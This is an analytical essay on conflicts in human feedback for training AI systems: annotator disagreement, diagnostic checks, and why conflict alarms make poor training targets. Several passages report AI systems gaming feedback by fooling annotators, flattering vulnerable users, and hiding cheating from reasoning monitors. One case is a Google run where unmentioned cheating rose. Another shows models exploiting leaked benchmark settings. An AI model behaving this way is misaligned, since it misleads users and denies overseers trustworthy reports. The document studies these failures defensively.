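
BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all n answers, and the strength of each preference does not affect it. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. A method that uses ratings can, at least if everyone uses the scale in the same way, but averages give great influence to a small group with extreme views.

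To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each answer. They then measured the share of the total variation in reward that came from differences between answers. For one version of the method, this share was 89 per cent with helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels and 53 per cent with both. The drop correctly indicates that context is missing. But the researchers count noisy and irrational judgment as hidden context, so careless annotators could also produce a low share.

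Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why real annotators disagree. They counted a pair of answers as divisive if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39 per cent of pairs in a dataset called MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then classified samples of these pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, of which these were among the most common:

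| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. This is convincing for unclear requests. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one answer described the database while the other imitated its command line. Annotators could reasonably prefer either.

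The conclusion is less secure for length, the largest cause. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and annotators may prefer long answers as a matter of taste or because they mistake length for thoroughness. The classification doesn't separate these two reasons, but only the second is a weakness that a system can exploit. The row for errors is also ambiguous, since some annotators may have missed a mistake that others noticed, or all of them may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

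### Toast and cake

A person's words and choices can also conflict. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Her choices are the better guide to what she wants if she said toast to impress her friends, but her words are the better guide if she wants to eat healthily and gives in when she sees cake.

Economists call what people say they want a stated preference and what their choices imply a revealed preference. The two can conflict even when a person's views are stable. Alice may want cake every day and also say every day that she would like to be someone who eats toast. A chatbot user may likewise ask for honest criticism of a short story, then press thumbs-up only when the chatbot praises it. Neither the request nor the rating is a mistake, and which one the chatbot should follow depends on what the developer wants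 to use the feedback to decide.

### Why the annotator was asked

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking people to judge a system's outputs. In the extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence model, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority model, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it will affect.

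| Role | What counts as an error | Should annotators agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A judgment the developer wouldn't have made | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | A false judgment | Yes |
| Evidence about a community | A wrong picture of what the community thinks | Not necessarily |
| Authority | A judgment outside reasonable limits | Not necessarily |

The distinction matters because the same judgment can be an error in one role and not in another, and a single ranking in the ibuprofen example mixes three questions. The safety of the recommended dose is a question of fact, so annotators who prefer a dangerous dose are wrong, however many of them there are. Coyne would mostly leave matters of style, such as whether the answer should sound warm or formal, to the developer, so neither the doctors' brevity nor the annotators' taste settles them. A representative panel may be the right group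 to decide whether a chatbot should advise on medicines at all or always send people to a pharmacist.

Coyne finds that developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model with its own preferences, and it screened out applicants who often disagreed with its researchers, which fits the extension model. But the team's instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and annotators could have taken this as a request for the company's view, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little. It could also produce conflict between channels, if annotators are reminded of company policy when ranking but asked for their own opinion when rating.

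Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing a role for each. This would prevent a vote on tone from deciding a question about dosage. The qualities would still conflict, as Coyne acknowledges, because the developer must still decide how much each one counts.

A developer also can't choose the raters' role after seeing the results. Raters have authority only if they form a representative panel and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. A few dozen contractors hired for their speed or their agreement with the company don't gain that authority because the company likes their verdict.

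### Discarding conflicts and excusing errors

Developers commonly remove disagreement from their data. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out examples on which annotators strongly disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. Other developers take a majority vote, and the resulting reward model may favour one side of a divisive pair as strongly as it would favour an answer that everyone liked. AI judges do much the same. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8 per cent of divisive pairs and 73.1 per cent of pairs on which annotators agreed.

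Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. Many were requests that one system refused and another carried out, and in each of these cases the benchmark's AI judge preferred the system that complied. In six cases a system asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other system in five of them. Asking may well be the best response when people would want different answers, but a system rewarded by such a judge would learn to guess what the user meant.

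The researchers advise removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. This would stop judges from penalising reasonable refusals and questions, but it would also remove the cases where a developer most needs to know how the system behaves. A separate test for these prompts would preserve that information.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of keeping disagreement in the training data. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on majority votes. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 prompt and answer pairs to vote on. Each pair also had only about three raters, so a majority vote could easily discard the rating of the one person who had noticed a problem.

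The opposite mistake is to treat every conflict as a legitimate difference of opinion. Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed about 85.3 per cent of items, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even a 4 and a 5. Ordinary inconsistency would produce many such cases.

Recording errors as differences in taste does the most harm when the answers contain factual claims. Errors played a part in up to a quarter of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified. If a developer treats these disagreements as matters of taste, a correct objection, such as one from the doctor among the five lay annotators, is recorded as a minority preference. A system that tries to satisfy everyone may then give the wrong answer to the people who like it.

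Personalised systems add another risk if developers treat the liking for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found as a valid preference. Such a system could give the most flattery to the people who like it most, much as the simulated therapy chatbot singled out its vulnerable users.

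## Telling the causes apart after an alarm

When a statistical test finds more conflict between rankings and demonstrations than noise can explain, the developer knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the annotators, the human model, the system or the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Guessing is risky because the right response to one cause can make another worse. For example, giving less weight to an annotator who keeps dissenting helps if they are careless, but does harm if they are the only one who noticed a mistake.

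### What each cause should look like

The table below combines findings from separate research into careless annotators, human models and gamed feedback. Its entries are predictions, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Cause | Where the conflict appears | Same people answer again | More time or expert help | Another human model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless annotators | Certain people | Shrinks | Shrinks | Little change | Little change |
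| A blind spot that annotators share | Certain kinds of answer | Little change | Shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong human model | One channel, whoever uses it | Little change | Little change | Shrinks | Little change |
| Gamed feedback | Answers from later checkpoints | Little change | Shrinks if the help exposes the trick | Little change | Grows |
| Different questions or values | One wording, or one group of people | Little change | Little change | Shrinks if each question or group gets its own reward | Little change |

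Gamed feedback is hard to tell apart from a shared blind spot because it exploits things that annotators can't see. The two look the same at any one moment and differ only in their trend during training, which a developer can't measure without earlier checkpoints.

A wrong human model and a real difference in what people want are also hard to tell apart. In both cases, the disagreement persists on a retest but disappears once the human model is flexible enough, because a model that gives each feedback channel its own reward can fit any conflict between channels. To separate the two causes, the developer has to ask people what they meant or check whether the more flexible model predicts new feedback.

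People with no real preference can look careless, since both they and careless people give inconsistent answers to the same question. Extra time should make only the careless people more consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to such a scheme. They would discount answers from people with no preference, redesign questions that make people come up with one on the spot, repair the form or screen annotators when the measurement fails, and train on the preferences that remain. Their scheme doesn't cover systems that game the feedback.

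*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers gaming but not human error. It presents detectors for six ways of earning reward without doing the job, tested on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from games and simulated tasks. The detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the gaming, and 78.4 per cent of their flags were correct. But two of the six compare the reward with the true objective, which a developer who relies on human feedback doesn't have.

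### Checks from cheapest to most expensive

Once the developer has ruled out a software bug, the easiest check is to ask the same people the same questions again. Some conflicts will disappear whatever the cause. If each channel is right 88 per cent of the time and noise explains every conflict, about 21 per cent of the conflicting items should conflict again. If half the items are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier calculation, the figure rises to 31 per cent, because most of the conflicts come from the hard half. A repeat rate well above that suggests a stable cause.

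Repeating a question can show whether someone's answer is stable, but it is less clear that it can show why. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 200 texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74 per cent of the time. The researchers had proposed that people who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers have different points of view, while people who also change their own answers are facing an ambiguous or difficult item, or working badly.

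To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not significantly match the patterns of agreement (p = 0.26). This may be because their labels were unreliable rather than because the theory is wrong, since the researchers agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task). Still, this is the most direct test of part of the table above, and its result did not support the theory.

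A retest can also change how people understand the task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores agreed little. When two of them rescored 250 texts, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. They had probably moved towards a shared understanding of the scale, so the original disagreement may have come from unclear instructions rather than carelessness.

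The developer learns more if people also review the reasons for their judgments. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choice. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and marked which ones made sense.

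The annotators rejected 11 per cent of their own explanations. When the researchers kept only the labels that annotators still endorsed, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted, though removing unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement. Even then, there were still 1.28 different labels per pair on average, so errors explained only part of the disagreement. The annotators had also read each other's reasons, which may have led some of them to reject a sound answer.

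An AI model can help decide which labels to review first. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, judge the explanations. Of the 100 labels it rated most suspicious, the annotators had themselves rejected 46, compared with about 15 in a random 100.

If the conflict survives a retest, the developer can give the same items to new annotators. If the conflict then disappears, it came from the first group. In medicine, though, replacing annotators may resolve little of the conflict. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Differences between physicians explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent. The other 81.8 per cent depended on the case or on chance.

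In one study, physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, and removing the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians lowered that rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No physician judged a case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation is ordinary inconsistency. The study measured only disagreement between people within one feedback channel, so it is indirect evidence about conflict between channels.

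The new annotators should include people from different groups, in case the conflict reflects differences in the groups' values. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, the method for finding annotators who click through the work, by allowing each group to have its own right answer. In simulations with an 80 per cent majority and a 20 per cent minority, its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the developer has to choose the groups beforehand, and when real differences between groups are rare, the method overestimates how often they occur.

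The next check is to give annotators more time, better tools or expert help, which should reduce the conflict if an answer has fooled them. Sometimes they need more facts about the case instead. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the request was unclear or lacked information, compared with 13.4 per cent when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent when nothing was. These categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so completing the requests would reduce disagreement but leave most of it in place.

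Help can also make annotators agree by leading them all to the same answer. Higher agreement can mean either less random variation or the loss of meaningful differences, according to *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling videos with AI suggestions. In the medical case, it would therefore be safer to give annotators a list of drug interactions than a doctor's verdict on the two answers.

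Refitting the human model needs little new feedback at first, but it takes skilled work. The developer can test a few alternative assumptions chosen in advance, for example that raters use the scale differently or that demonstrators were short of time.

To compare checkpoints, the developer collects both kinds of feedback again on unlabelled answers from several saved versions of the system. If the conflict grows from version to version, a method introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) might help the developer find which part of the training caused it. The method measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

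A held-out channel, such as specialist review, comes last because specialists' time is expensive and each decision the developer bases on their verdicts makes them a less independent check.

Cost isn't the only consideration. If a chatbot is already recommending doses to patients, a pharmacist should look at its answers first.

### Two verdicts on the same alarm

Suppose the developer collects 100 questions like the one about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. Each has a short, cautious answer and a long, confident one from the system. The annotators' rankings conflict with the doctors' demonstrations on 60 of them, while noise would explain about 20. The table gives two invented sets of results from the follow-up checks.

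| Check | Results A | Results B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in the first round | 60 | 60 |
| Same annotators rank again | 58 | 59 |
| New lay annotators rank | 61 | 57 |
| Annotators get more time and a list of drug interactions | 23 | 56 |
| Doctors choose between the two answers, replacing their demonstrations | 57 | 19 |
| Answers come from an early checkpoint | 25 | 58 |
| Long answers that pharmacists call unsafe, out of the 60 in conflict | 44 | 2 |

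In A, the most likely cause is gamed feedback. The annotators give steady answers, and new annotators agree with them, but most of the conflict disappears when annotators can look up drug interactions. The doctors still prefer the short answers when they see both. The early checkpoint showed little unusual conflict, so training has probably made the system better at sounding right to people who can't check it. The developer should stop training on these rankings.

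In B, the developer has misread the demonstrations. The doctors also prefer the long answers when they see both, and the pharmacists find nearly all of those answers safe. The doctors may have written briefly because they were busy. The developer should stop treating the length of their answers as evidence of what they prefer. Returning to an early checkpoint wouldn't help and could throw away real improvements.

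The first two checks give almost the same results in A and B. A developer who stopped there would know that the annotators weren't careless, but could still choose the wrong remedy.

Real results would probably be less clear. If extra time reduced the conflicts to 40 and using the doctors' choices reduced them to 38, both causes might be present. The developer could then make both changes at once and check whether the number of remaining conflicts was close to the noise floor.

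### Matching the response to the cause

Each response can do damage if the diagnosis is wrong:

| Cause | Response | Risk if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Careless annotators | Give their feedback less weight | Ignoring people who noticed what others missed |
| A shared blind spot | Give those items to experts, or give annotators better tools | Wasting expert time on matters of taste |
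| Unclear or mismatched questions | Rewrite the instructions | Training people to hide a real difference |
| Wrong human model | Widen the uncertainty and ask | Making the system hesitate for no reason |
| Gamed feedback | Stop optimising and return to an earlier checkpoint | Losing a real improvement |
| Different values | Keep both answers | Treating a factual error as a matter of taste |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and regular audits when annotators' standards change over time, and guidelines for the specific policy when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When a trained system produces unusual answers, the book recommends collecting new data and using adversarial prompts. But new data won't solve gaming if they come from annotators with the same blind spot.

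When annotators have understood a word differently, the right response is to rewrite the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for this by interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or by testing statistically whether groups respond differently to particular questions. They warn against personalising a system in such cases, because the fault is in the question and people's values may not differ.

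Some developers discard contradictory labels without looking for the cause. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors, but keeps labels that give the answers different grades in the same order. Removing inconsistent labels is reasonable when they are slips, but applying the same rule to ratings and rankings would also delete stable reversals like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers.

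Collecting varied opinions is not enough to keep both answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. The developer could store each label with the question and group it came from, and let the system ask users which kind of answer they want.

While the cause is unclear, it usually makes sense to pause training on the disputed feedback, because the developer can easily restart training but can't undo the advice that a released system has given.

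### Why the alarm shouldn't become a training target

It may seem natural to penalise the system for causing conflict. Suppose the developer subtracts the chance of conflict from the approval that each kind of answer earns. All the numbers here are invented:

| Kind of answer | Approval | Chance of conflict | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Fools the annotators | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
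| Fools the annotators and the experts | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, the system learns to fool the annotators, and the frequent conflict alerts the developer. With the penalty, honest answers score highest until training finds answers that fool both groups. No penalty is large enough to prevent this, because those answers earn more approval than honest ones and cause less conflict. The alarm then stops while the system is still cheating, much as it would have with the booking chatbot that learned to talk people out of their trips.

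Baum (2026) similarly warns in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can make a system better at evading an imperfect safety monitor.

A Google training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning provides an analogy. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If cheating itself also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common.

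In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model mentioned its cheating at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. The evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and written reasoning isn't a feedback channel. But the developer's problem would be the same, because the warning sign became rarer while the behaviour it was supposed to reveal became more common.

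A developer can create this pressure without adding a penalty, because choosing the version with the least conflict out of many also favours versions that satisfy both channels, whether or not their behaviour is good. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied a similar problem in which language models searched for programs that would score well on a benchmark. Three of the 12 task descriptions revealed the settings reserved for the final test, and in each case at least one model wrote a program that listed those settings. When the researchers removed this information, failures that it had hidden became visible.

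Rules against such tricks didn't help much. One task banned programs from having certain values built in. The winning program read the value from its input, which the rule allowed, but then ran different code depending on the value. A rule against answers that make the two channels disagree could fail in the same way, by teaching the system to avoid whatever they are known to disagree about.

The developer can still respond to an alarm by stopping training, correcting the instructions or replacing a faulty reward model. To check whether the correction worked, the developer needs evidence that has not influenced the training or the choice of version, such as a review by new experts.

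If the developer pays annotators a bonus for consistent ratings and rankings, they can earn it by remembering which answer they chose and giving it the higher score. This lowers the conflict rate even if their judgment hasn't improved.
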